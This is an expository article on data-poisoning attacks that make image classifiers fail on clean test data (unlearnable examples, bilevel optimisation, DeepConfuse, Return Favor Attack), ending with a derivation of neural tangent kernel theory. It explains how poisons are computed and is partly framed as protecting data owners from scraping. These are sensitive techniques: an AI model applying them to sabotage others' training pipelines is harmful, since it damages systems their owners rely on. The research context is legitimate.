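# Generalisation attacks: altering training data so that a model fails on clean test data

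## What a generalisation attack is

A generalisation attack makes small changes to a machine-learning model's training data so that the model is accurate during training but inaccurate on unaltered data afterwards. The attacker changes only the data, not the model or the code that trains it, and the changes are usually too faint for a person to notice. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Often the owners of the pictures have the most reason to use the attack, because they want to stop strangers from training on them.

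Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, imperceptibly altered all 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks. They trained a common neural network, ResNet-18, once on the originals and once on the altered copies, and tested both versions on clean photographs from outside the training data. The version trained on the originals labelled 94.77% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 19.93% for the version trained on the altered copies. Someone who had scraped the altered collection from the web might well notice nothing wrong during training. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* that such a model can reach high accuracy on its training data and still mislabel clean pictures.

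Call whoever alters the data the poisoner, and whoever trains on it the trainer.

### How a model learns, and what it means to generalise

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and calculates a probability for each label. The calculation depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random parameter values and searches for better ones, using a loss function to measure the model's error on a training set of pictures with their correct labels. The usual loss function for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten labels has a loss of −log(1/10), about 2.3, while one that gives the correct label a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.01.

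Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step the trainer's software computes the gradient, the direction in which the average loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the average loss on the training set, and η for the step size. After many thousands of steps, the training loss is often close to zero.

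A model that only labels its training pictures correctly is of little use, since the trainer already had those labels. The trainer wants the model to generalise, which means to label pictures outside the training set correctly. To measure this, the trainer sets aside a test set that plays no part in training and counts the share of it that the finished model labels correctly. When the test pictures are unaltered, this share is the clean test accuracy, which researchers use to judge a generalisation attack. The trainer also holds back a validation set to guide decisions during training. Many trainers, for instance, stop once accuracy on the validation set no longer improves.

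The procedure assumes that the training data resemble the data the model will later be used on. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of work on poisoned training data, starts from this assumption, which the poisoner tries to break. An experiment in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) suggests what a network learns instead. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on altered CIFAR-10 photographs, then added the same alterations to clean test photographs at random, so that a picture of a ship might carry an alteration computed for a frog. In 96.36% of cases the network gave the label that belonged to the alteration, which shows that it had learned the faint pattern and made little use of the photograph.

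If a trainer takes the validation set from the same scraped collection, those pictures carry the pattern too, so validation accuracy will probably look fine. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that routine monitoring of accuracy usually detects this kind of poisoning. The trainer needs clean data for that monitoring to work.

### The aims of poisoning

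Tampering with training data is called data poisoning, and poisoners have different aims. Cinà and colleagues use the example of a street sign classifier. An indiscriminate poisoner wants it to misread signs in general. A targeted poisoner wants it to read one particular stop sign as a speed limit and does not care about the rest. A backdoor poisoner adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner, to some training pictures, so that the trained classifier gives a label of the poisoner's choosing whenever the patch appears and otherwise behaves normally. Only indiscriminate poisoning is a generalisation attack. Yuan and Wu (2021) brought the term into work on deep networks with *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*. They use "integrity" attacks as the name for those that let someone steer the model's behaviour later, including backdoors.

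Some of these aims are much easier to notice than others. A targeted attack leaves overall accuracy unchanged, and *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) presents this as an advantage because nobody can detect the attack from the model's overall performance. *Diversity Matters* (2026) counts a backdoor attack as successful only if the model keeps near-normal accuracy on clean inputs. A generalisation attack, by contrast, has to lower accuracy on clean data. Huang and colleagues conclude that data owners can't use a backdoor to keep their data from being useful, because the resulting model still works on clean pictures.

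A generalisation attack alters a model's training data so that the trained model fails on unaltered inputs. An evasion attack instead alters an input to a model that has already been trained, without changing the model.

### What the poisoner may change, and what the poisoner knows

A dirty-label poisoner changes the labels of training examples and may also change the pictures. The crudest version, label flipping, changes only the labels, for example by marking some birds as ships. A clean-label poisoner alters the pictures and leaves every label correct. Yuan and Wu explain that dirty-label poisoning is normally easier because the poisoner controls both the pictures and the labels, which both affect the loss. Often, however, the poisoner cannot control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform but antivirus software assigns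 its label. An owner who poisons their own picture library has another reason to keep the labels correct, since wrong labels would make the library useless to its legitimate users.

The budget, written ε, limits how much the poisoner may change any single colour value. If x is the original picture and x + δ the poisoned one, every entry of δ must lie between −ε and ε. The common choice for colour photographs is 8/255, which lets a value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 change by at most 8. Researchers generally treat a change this small as invisible. Budgets vary, and Yuan and Wu allow 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A change of 0.3 is nearly a third of the way from black to white.

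Results at different budgets are hard to compare because an attack's effect can depend almost entirely on its budget. Liu and colleagues retested CUDA, a method that passes all the pictures of a class through the same random filter. In its original form, CUDA changes colour values by about 22/255 on average, and a network trained on the output reached a clean test accuracy of 24.74%. When they clipped the changes to 8/255, the attack lost most of its effect and accuracy rose to 87.45%.

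The poisoning rate is the fraction of the training set that the poisoner has altered. Cinà and colleagues call rates up to 10% small and rates up to 30% medium. Most experiments on generalisation attacks poison the whole training set, on the assumption that the data owner controls all of it. This assumption favours the attack, because a trainer who merges pictures from several sources ends up with a much lower rate, and the attack then loses most of its effect on overall accuracy.

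Poisoners also differ in how much they know about the trainer's system. A white-box poisoner knows everything about it, including the type of network (its architecture) and, in some accounts, the final parameters. A black-box poisoner knows nothing about the model. A grey-box poisoner has partial knowledge, which for Yuan and Wu means knowing the architecture but not the parameters. A poisoner without access to the trainer's model usually works with a stand-in, called a surrogate, and hopes that the poison will transfer to the real one. Papers use these terms differently. Cinà and colleagues have no grey-box category and count surrogate attacks as black-box even when the poisoner knows something about the data or the model. The black-box poisoner in *Diversity Matters* has the entire clean training set and doesn't know only how the trainer will use it.

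### Sabotage, protection and the names of the attack

The earliest generalisation attacks were sabotage. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. A 2008 attack targeted spam filters. The attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence, and a filter that learned from these messages began to throw out legitimate mail. They wanted to make the filter so unreliable that people would stop using it.

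Deep learning gave data owners a reason to use these attacks. Companies and researchers collect training pictures from the web, often without asking, and some owners object. Huang and colleagues describe a person who posts selfies but does not want them in a face-recognition system. Yuan and Wu mention healthcare and music-streaming services, whose data might otherwise end up in a surveillance model or a music generator. Owners also have legal remedies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, point to lawsuits such as Getty Images v. Stability AI and to the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content. But litigation comes after the misuse, whereas an owner can poison a picture before posting it.

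Many researchers require attacks to be faint, clean-label and black-box because they want people to be able to protect their photos with them. An altered picture must still work as a profile photo, and its owner cannot know what network a stranger will train on it or change the alteration once the picture is out. Protection is therefore harder in the black-box case. Zhang and colleagues observe that the white-box case is more informative for sabotage, because it shows the worst that could happen.

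Huang and colleagues tested the selfie scenario on a small scale. They altered the photographs of 50 people in a face collection, left those of 10,525 others unchanged, and trained a recognition model on the mixture. On clean photographs, the model identified the 50 people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. But it still did well at judging whether two photographs of the 50 showed the same person, because it had learned from the unprotected faces how to compare faces in general. Zhang and colleagues report that there is little evidence from outside the laboratory for any of this family of protective methods.

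With an owner as the poisoner, the usual security vocabulary comes apart. An author who thinks about the algorithm calls the poisoner the attacker. An author who thinks about the owner's rights calls the same person the defender, and the scraper becomes the attacker. The name of the attack changes as well:

| Source | Name for the attack or its product | Poisoner | Trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Wu | generalisation attack | attacker | data consumer |
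| Hapuarachchi and Xiong | generalisation attack | data owner | unauthorised user |
| Liu and colleagues | unlearnable examples | defender | attacker |
| Zhang and colleagues | unlearnable examples | protector | adversary |
| Cinà and colleagues | indiscriminate poisoning | attacker | victim or defender |
| NIST | availability poisoning | attacker | defender |

"Availability" comes from computer security, where it means that legitimate users can rely on a system when they need it. NIST uses the word more broadly than the machine-learning papers do, and includes attacks that only make a model slow or costly to run. "Indiscriminate" describes how the errors spread. Huang and colleagues coined "unlearnable examples", which refers to the poisoned data, nearly always from the data owner's point of view. A few papers say "delusive attack", which Liu and colleagues associate with 2021 work by Lue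 Tao and others. The optimisation problem is broadly the same under each name, but researchers who prefer different names sometimes want different results from it.

### What counts as success

To interpret a clean test accuracy of 20%, a reader needs to know the accuracy of the same network after training on unpoisoned data and the accuracy expected from chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes and 50% for two. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Huang and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94.77% to 19.93%, so the poison removed about 88% of the network's gain over chance. Yuan and Wu also tested on photographs of two classes, bulbuls and jellyfish. Their best result against a network called DenseNet-121 was a fall from 98.40% to 72.80%, which removed a little over half of the gain over chance.

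Accuracy can also fall below chance. On MNIST, Yuan and Wu reduced one network's accuracy from 96.26% to 1.20%. A network that had learned nothing about digits would be right about one time in ten, so one that is wrong almost every time must have learned something about the right answers. Liu and colleagues find that some earlier papers aim for the lowest possible accuracy and others for accuracy close to random guessing. They prefer random guessing because the goal is to keep the trainer from extracting anything useful. Although a saboteur has no reason to care about the difference, it might matter to a data owner. If a poisoned model labels every bird a ship and every ship a truck, a trainer who notices can rename the outputs and have a working classifier.

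## The two-level optimisation problem behind the attack

The poisoner has to choose the perturbations before the trainer starts, but the attack succeeds or fails on the model that comes out at the end. To choose well, the poisoner must work out how training would respond to each possible change in the data. Yuan and Wu write this as one optimisation problem with another inside it. For a clean-label attack it reads:

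choose P to maximise L_val(θ*(P)), with every entry of P between −ε and ε,

where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises L_train(θ, P).

P is the full set of perturbations, with one number for each colour value of each training picture. L_train(θ, P) is the average loss of a model with parameters θ on the perturbed pictures and their correct labels. Training produces the parameters θ*(P), which depend on P. L_val is the average loss on a set of clean pictures that the poisoner holds back to represent the unaltered data the model will be given later. This set is separate from the trainer's own validation set. Yuan and Wu held back 15% of the training pictures for this purpose. Their full formula also has a term for changes to the labels, which a clean-label poisoner sets to zero.

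Researchers call this a two-level or bilevel problem, in which the trainer solves the inner level and the poisoner solves the outer one. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) compares it to a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The poisoner leads by releasing the data, and the trainer replies by training on it. The trainer wants a low loss on the perturbed pictures, while the poisoner wants a high loss on clean ones, so their aims are not exact opposites. A poisoner who maximised the training loss instead would have an easier problem, but Lu and colleagues warn that the training loss may not reflect the damage on test data.

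The formula uses a loss, even though the poisoner cares about accuracy, because accuracy has no useful gradient. Accuracy jumps when the model's label for a picture changes from right to wrong, and its gradient is zero between jumps.

Many early attacks added a few examples without changing the existing data. L_train then covers both the clean data and the added examples, and the poisoner optimises only the added ones.

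### Why the gradient is expensive

For CIFAR-10, P contains about 154 million numbers (50,000 pictures with 3,072 colour values each). The poisoner can't test changes one at a time, since every test would require a new training run. The practical option is gradient ascent, in which the poisoner computes the gradient of L_val with respect to all of P at once, takes a small step in that direction, clips the result to the budget and repeats.

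The perturbations don't appear in L_val directly. They affect it only by changing the trained parameters, and Lu and colleagues point out that a poisoner who ignores this and holds the parameters fixed gets a gradient of zero. The chain rule splits the true gradient into two factors:

dL_val/dP = (dL_val/dθ*) × (dθ*/dP)

The first factor is easy to compute, because any training software can calculate the gradient of a loss with respect to the parameters. The second factor is how far each trained parameter would shift if one colour value in one training picture changed slightly. This is hard to compute because the trained parameters result from thousands of gradient steps.

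A perturbation affects each of those steps in two ways. It changes the gradient directly, because the perturbed picture is part of the training loss. It has also altered all the earlier steps, so the model now computes its gradient at a different place. If S_t stands for dθ_t/dP, the sensitivity of the parameters after t steps, then

S_{t+1} = S_t − η (H_t S_t + M_t)

Here M_t is the direct effect, the derivative of the training gradient with respect to the perturbations. H_t is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and H_t S_t is the effect carried over from earlier steps. The recursion starts from S_0 = 0, since the random starting parameters don't depend on the data, and continues until training ends.

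In practice nobody stores S_t, because it would be enormous. Software can get the same gradient by working backwards from the final loss, but then it needs the intermediate results of every training step. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), a straightforward implementation would need terabytes of storage even for a toy model trained on MNIST. The result is enough for only one step of gradient ascent, because once P changes, the trained parameters are out of date and the poisoner has to train again.

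### How convex models avoid the problem

Some older kinds of model let the poisoner skip the training run. Their training loss is convex, which means that its graph over the parameters has the shape of a single bowl. Wherever the gradient is zero, the loss is at its minimum. The poisoner can therefore replace the whole inner problem with an equation:

∇_θ L_train(θ*, P) = 0

This is the simplest case of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of an optimisation problem and also cover problems with constraints. The equation must still hold when P changes slightly, so θ* must shift by exactly the amount that keeps the gradient at zero.

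Take a model with a single parameter θ, trained to minimise the total squared distance to n numbers. At the minimum, the differences θ − x_i add up to zero. If the poisoner raises one of the numbers by a small amount, the sum stays at zero only if θ rises by 1/n of that amount. So the sensitivity is 1/n, and the poisoner has found it without simulating any training. With many parameters, the same argument gives

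dθ*/dP = −H⁻¹ M

where H and M are the same second derivatives as before, but taken only at the end of training. It makes no difference how the trainer got there.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applies this method to the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Only the training points on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of it determine the boundary's position. As long as no point enters or leaves these groups, a small change to the data moves the boundary smoothly, and the KKT conditions become linear equations for the movement.

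Their poisoner adds one point to the training set. The point starts as a copy of an example from one class, with its label flipped to the other. The poisoner computes the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the point, moves the point a small fixed distance along the gradient, and solves the SVM again, repeating these steps until the loss stops rising. The steps have to be small because the gradient equations no longer hold once a training point changes group.

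Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of MNIST digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0), with 100 training images and 500 validation images for each pair. In the runs they illustrate, one added image raised the error on test digits from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping a label without altering the image raised the error much less. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the added image was about 1% of the training data and had a wrong label, and the attacker knew all the other training data. The change was also visible, as the poisoned 7 had begun to look like a 1. When the researchers added more images, the error grew steadily on average but varied a lot from run to run.

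*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) extended the method to a general framework, with logistic regression and linear regression as further examples.

### Why the method fails for deep networks

The loss of a deep network has many local minima, and a point with zero gradient may be a poor local minimum or not a minimum at all. The minimum that training reaches depends on the random start and the order of the data, but the KKT equation includes neither. The formula for dθ*/dP can still produce a value, but as Engstrom and colleagues note, that value is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

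The Hessian is also a practical obstacle. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that for a model with p parameters, storing the Hessian takes memory proportional to p² and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. The network they wanted to attack was small by today's standards, with about 450,000 parameters, but its Hessian would have had around 200 billion entries. An attacker can compute the product of the Hessian and a vector without storing the Hessian. However, this approach still requires the trainer to have solved the inner problem almost exactly, and people who train deep networks usually stop long before the gradient reaches zero.

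A poisoner could instead compute the poison against a convex surrogate and hope that it transfers. The evidence that this fails against deep networks is weaker than Yuan and Wu suggest when they say that earlier work showed it. Muñoz-González and colleagues crafted ten poisoned digits against logistic regression, added them to 1,000 clean ones and trained a convolutional network, the standard type for images, on the mixture. The poison was "totally ineffective", but ten digits crafted against the convolutional network itself barely raised its error either. The experiment therefore can't show whether the poison transferred poorly or ten digits were too few to affect this network. In the same paper, poison made with linear models on spam and ransomware data noticeably harmed a neural network with ten hidden units, though less than it harmed other linear models.

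Yuan and Wu also cite *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which traces transfer to two main factors, the target model's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Neither factor always rules out transfer from a convex model to a network, but nobody had a convex surrogate that worked reliably against deep networks, and researchers turned to approximating the training run itself.

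### Early approximations for deep networks

Muñoz-González and colleagues kept the dependence on training but replaced the exact inner solution with a fixed number of gradient steps, between 60 and 200 for most of the models they attacked. In their method, back-gradient optimisation, the poisoner trains for that many steps and computes the gradient of the validation loss at the final parameters. The poisoner then works backwards through the steps, at each one adding that step's contribution to the gradient for the poisoned example, adjusting the gradient for the parameters, and undoing the update to recover the previous parameters. This avoids having to store the training history.

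The reversal is only approximate because the original update used the gradient at the earlier parameters, and only the later parameters are available when undoing it. Engstrom and colleagues class ordinary stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) as not reversible for this purpose, and add that reversal causes numerical precision problems even where it is possible.

The method worked on simple models. Poisoning fewer than 6% of the training examples nearly doubled the error of logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits. Ten poisoned digits hardly affected the convolutional network, whereas ten crafted against logistic regression raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems fair. They optimised one example at a time, with repeated training for each, which would be impractical for 50,000 photographs.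 They also gave the poisoned examples wrong labels.

The 2017 algorithm retrains the model as the poison changes and differentiates through the training steps. Yuan and Wu instead describe this attack as assuming that the trained parameters are known and fixed. Their description does fit the Return Favor Attack, which *An Algorithm for Generating Invisible Data Poisoning Using Adversarial Noise* (Chan-Hon-Tong, 2018) introduced to remove the training run from the problem.

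The Return Favor Attack begins with the result the poisoner wants: a set of parameters θ_bad with which the model does badly on clean data. The poisoner then leaves θ_bad alone and solves

choose P to minimise L_train(θ_bad, P)

The poisoner alters each training picture so that the bad model gives its correct label a higher score. If the bad parameters fit the altered pictures well, training on those pictures may lead towards those parameters. The name comes from this two-way influence. Since θ_bad doesn't depend on P, the gradient is an ordinary one, and each small change to a picture needs only one pass through the network.

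The attack gives up any guarantee that training will reach θ_bad, since other parameters might fit the altered pictures just as well and also work on clean ones. Chan-Hon-Tong says that the algorithm has no theoretical justification and that the assumption behind it is "far from trivial". Yuan and Wu also point out that the change to each picture depends only on that picture and the fixed model, so the changes can't be planned to work together.

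In Chan-Hon-Tong's experiments, the attack cut clean test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 53% to 22% by changing colour values by about 1%. But the set-up made the task easier in two ways. First, the trainer used a frozen network, already trained on other photographs, and trained only an SVM on its output. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so the experiment avoided the main difficulty of deep networks. Second, Chan-Hon-Tong obtained the bad parameters by training the SVM on the test set and reversing the result. When the poisoner aimed for the good parameters instead, the same procedure raised accuracy to 78%. A poisoner with that much information about the test set can push the model either way, but a data owner would seldom have it.

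Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, restored the link between the perturbations and the training run. They had in mind an organisation that agrees to release internal data for review or academic research but doesn't want the recipients to build a working model from it. In their method, usually called DeepConfuse, a second neural network, the generator, takes in a picture and outputs a perturbation for it, so the poisoner doesn't have to optimise the perturbations one by one. The generator's last layer can only produce values between −ε and ε, which keeps every perturbation within the budget. The poisoner has to find the generator parameters, ξ, that do the most damage to a classifier trained on the perturbed pictures. Feng and colleagues measure the damage on the unaltered training pictures.

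The obvious procedure is to let the two networks take turns, with one update to the classifier on perturbed pictures and then one update to the generator to raise the classifier's loss on clean pictures. Feng and colleagues found that neither network settled down when they did this, so they separated the two phases:

1. Start a new classifier from random parameters and train it on perturbed pictures while the generator stays fixed. Record the classifier's parameters and the pictures used at every step.
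2. Go through the record from the beginning. At each step, calculate where one more update on the currently perturbed pictures would take the classifier, and measure the loss of that imagined classifier on clean pictures. Change ξ to make the loss higher.
3. Throw the classifier away and repeat.

They ran 500 of these rounds. They also describe a version that saves memory by not keeping the record. In this version, a copy of the generator learns while the classifier trains, then replaces the original at the end of the round.

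The approximation is in the second phase, where the generator's update accounts for a perturbation's effect on the next training step but not for how that effect builds up or fades over the thousands of steps that follow. In terms of the recursion above, it keeps the direct effect M_t and drops everything inherited from earlier steps. The attack still lowered the clean test accuracy of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 77% to 29%. On MNIST, the perturbations also ruined the performance of random forests and SVMs, which are not neural networks and were not used to make the perturbations. Yuan and Wu count DeepConfuse as a white-box attack because nothing in its design allows for a trainer whose parameters are unknown, though the results on other models suggest that it transferred fairly well.

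Yuan and Wu report that DeepConfuse takes five to seven days to poison CIFAR-10, which they attribute to poor convergence between two networks trained on opposing objectives. Even with good convergence, 500 rounds require training 500 classifiers from scratch. A company with a fixed archive could perhaps wait a week, but the delay would be awkward for anyone who adds pictures every day.

### Exact gradients through a whole training run

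Engstrom and colleagues have since overcome these limits by computing the exact gradient through complete training runs, for models with billions of parameters. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the state of training at a small number of points and reruns the steps in between whenever it needs the missing states. Its storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, but it needs as much extra computation as several training runs.

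When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training set-ups, the exact gradients were often infinite and generally did not help improve the data. The final loss, viewed as a function of the training data, can be so jagged that the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. They first had to make training smoother, for example by widening the network and scaling down its final output, which slightly reduced accuracy. With this smoother training, they cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92% to 78% by poisoning 2.5% of the training set, although they did not limit how visible the changes to those images could be.

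So a poisoner in 2026 can tackle the two-level problem directly, given enough computing power and a good guess at how the trainer will train the model. In 2021 Yuan and Wu could not do this for deep networks, so they replaced the training run with a formula that predicts a very wide network's outputs at any point in training.

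## How the neural tangent kernel replaces training with a formula

The formula depends on a kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how similar they are. For single numbers, the simplest kernel is their product, k(x, x′) = xx′, which is positive when the numbers have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. For two pictures, the kernel could be the inner product, which multiplies the matching colour values and adds up the results. Comparing raw colour values works poorly, though, because a picture of a ship may score low against the same picture with the ship moved a few pixels to the left.

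Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, compare inputs through the network instead. Take a network with a single output f(x; θ). Its gradient with respect to the parameters, ∇_θ f(x; θ), lists how fast the output for x would change as each parameter rises. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of these lists for two inputs:

k(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x; θ) · ∇_θ f(x′; θ)

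Two pictures count as similar if the same parameters push the network's output for both of them in the same direction.

A single training step shows why this comparison is useful. Suppose the trainer takes a gradient step on one picture x′ with label y′, using the squared loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². The parameters change by −η (f(x′) − y′) ∇_θ f(x′). To find the effect on another picture x, take the inner product of this change with the gradient for x:

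change in f(x) ≈ −η k(x, x′) (f(x′) − y′)

The NTK, k(x, x′), measures how much training on picture x′ changes the network's output for picture x. If it is zero, training on x′ does not change the output for x. If it is large and the output for x′ was too low, training on x′ raises the output for x as well. A poisoner needs to control how training pictures influence the outputs for clean ones.

Adding up the influence of all the training pictures gives an equation for the network's outputs. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives this equation but says the kernel "looks hopeless to work with". The kernel depends on every parameter, starts out random, and changes as the network trains.

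### Why the kernel stays nearly constant

These difficulties disappear in very wide networks. A network's width is the number of units in each hidden layer (the layers between the input and the output), or the number of channels if the network is convolutional. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of training approaches a fixed function that is the same for every random draw of the starting weights. They also proved that, in this limit, the kernel stays fixed throughout training.

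The limiting kernel depends only on the network's depth, the variance of its starting parameters and its nonlinearity (the function each unit applies to its input). The definition of the NTK contains no loss function, although Yuan and Wu add the loss to this list. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) likewise say in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that the kernel is a property of the model, not the training procedure.

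They explain the constancy with a very small network, which has one input number and one hidden layer of h units:

f(x; w) = (1/√h) Σ v_i σ(w_i x)

Here σ is a smooth nonlinearity, the w_i are the weights that training changes, and each v_i stays at +1 or −1. Differentiating with respect to the weights and taking the inner product gives

k(x, x′) = (1/h) Σ xx′ σ′(w_i x) σ′(w_i x′)

The kernel is an average over h random units. When h is large, it is close to its expected value, so two networks with different random starts have nearly the same kernel. The kernel can change during training only if the gradient changes, and the second derivatives determine how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. For weight w_i, the second derivative is v_i σ″(w_i x) x²/√h, which shrinks towards zero as h grows, while the kernel stays about the same size. In a wide enough network, the gradient therefore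 hardly changes over the distance that the weights travel.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin prove that the kernel is constant exactly when the model is linear in its parameters, which means that its gradient with respect to them is constant. Such a model's output can still depend on the picture in a complicated way.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin argue that small weight movements can't explain why a wide network's kernel stays constant, though researchers often give that explanation. Each weight does move very little, as *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) confirms, and only the combined effect of all the weights changes the output. But Liu, Zhu and Belkin point out that the total distance the weights travel does not shrink with width. They also give a counterexample in which the output of a wide network passes through one more nonlinear function. The weights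 can start at the same values and move by the same amounts as before, yet the kernel now changes substantially. This counterexample seems decisive, and it means that width alone doesn't guarantee a constant kernel. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network generally makes the kernel change too.

Lee and colleagues extended the result to the whole course of training. They replaced the network with its first-order Taylor expansion, the linear approximation at the starting parameters θ₀:

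f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇_θ f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

They proved that the outputs of the network and of this linear version stay close throughout training, and that as the network gets wider, the gap between them shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

### What the theory assumes

The proofs need extremely wide networks. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for networks with one hidden layer and calculates the widths it requires. For 16 training examples, the theorem applies only to networks with more than 10¹⁵ hidden units. Nobody could build such a network, but the number comes from worst-case bounds, so it doesn't show that narrower networks behave differently. In a small test by Jacot and colleagues, the kernel of a network of width 500 grew visibly over 200 training steps, while at width 10,000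 it stayed almost fixed.

Huang and Deng (2026) note in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that a constant kernel also can't capture feature learning, in which a real network reorganises its internal representation of the data as it trains. If the kernel is fixed, the network's measure of how similar two pictures are stays the same throughout training.

The theory also assumes small steps. The derivation below treats training as continuous, but real training takes discrete steps, which overshoot if they are too large. Lee and colleagues prove their result for step sizes below a threshold that depends on the kernel. They also assume that every step uses the whole training set, whereas most training uses small random batches.

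The last assumption is squared loss, which makes the push on each output proportional to its error. For classification, the trainer writes each label as a row of numbers, for example with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and trains the network to reproduce it. Most image classifiers use cross-entropy instead. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, explain that under cross-entropy the outputs have to grow without limit to fit ordinary labels perfectly, which takes the parameters out of the region where the kernel is constant. They show that the trainer can keep the kernel constant by penalising parameters for moving away from their starting values, or by using label smoothing, which gives each wrong class a small positive target probability. But even with a constant kernel, the equation for the outputs under cross-entropy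 is not linear, and its solution is no longer a simple formula in time.

### Deriving the prediction

Suppose there are n training pictures and m clean validation pictures. Let K_nn be the n × n table of NTK values between training pictures, and K_mn the m × n table of NTK values between validation and training pictures. Y holds the training labels, with one column for each class. f_n(t) and f_m(t) are the network's outputs on the training and validation pictures after t steps.

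The training error is r(t) = f_n(t) − Y. Every training picture influences every other in proportion to its own error and the NTK between them, so

dr/dt = −η K_nn r

This uses the total loss over the training set. For the average loss, divide η by n.

With a single training picture, K_nn is just a number k, and the equation describes exponential decay: r(t) = e^(−ηkt) r(0). With many pictures the solution has the same form, except that it uses the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 and so on, where I is the identity matrix:

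r(t) = exp(−η K_nn t) r(0)

Assume for now that the network's outputs start at zero, so that r(0) = −Y. The validation pictures play no part in training, but their outputs respond to the training errors through K_mn:

df_m/dt = −η K_mn r(t) = η K_mn exp(−η K_nn t) Y

Since the kernel doesn't change, integrating from 0 to t gives the prediction:

f_m(t) = K_mn K_nn⁻¹ (I − exp(−η K_nn t)) Y

The part to the right of the inverse, (I − exp(−η K_nn t)) Y, is the network's output on the training pictures at time t. It starts at zero and approaches the labels. The factor K_nn⁻¹ corrects for the overlap between training pictures, so that ten near-copies of one picture don't count ten times. Multiplying by K_mn then gives the predictions for the validation pictures. If training never stops, the exponential vanishes and leaves K_mn K_nn⁻¹ Y, the solution of kernel regression.

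The inverse exists only if every eigenvalue of K_nn is positive. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel meets this condition when the inputs are distinct vectors of equal length, the network has at least one hidden layer, and its nonlinearity is not a polynomial.

### The link to Gaussian processes

Before training, a real network's outputs are random, not zero. In a wide network, each output is a sum of many small random contributions, so by the central limit theorem it follows a normal distribution. The outputs for any finite set of pictures follow a joint normal distribution, and a random function with this property is called a Gaussian process.

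The kernel of this Gaussian process, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, gives the covariance between the network's outputs for two pictures before training. The NTK, by contrast, governs how the outputs change during training. In the infinite-width limit, the NTK is the sum of the NNGP kernel and a second term. Jacot and colleagues identify the NNGP kernel with learning in the last layer and the second term with learning in all the earlier layers.

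The starting outputs enter the solution linearly, so the trained network's outputs are also normally distributed at every time t. Because the starting outputs have mean zero, the formula for f_m(t) gives the mean prediction over all the random starts the trainer might have used. This suits a poisoner, who can't know which random start the trainer will use, although any single network will deviate somewhat from the mean.

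Bayesian statistics often uses a Gaussian process as a starting distribution over functions, which is then updated on data. Lee and colleagues show that gradient descent on a wide network generally gives a different distribution from this update, though the two agree if training changes only the last layer. The difference does not matter for poisoning, because the poisoner wants to predict what gradient descent will produce.

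### Which patterns the network learns first

Eigenvectors make the formula easier to read. An eigenvector of K_nn is a pattern of numbers, one for each training picture, that multiplication by K_nn only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, λ. Any set of labels is a sum of such patterns, and the network learns each pattern independently of the others. By time t it has learned the fraction

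1 − exp(−ηλt)

of a pattern with eigenvalue λ.

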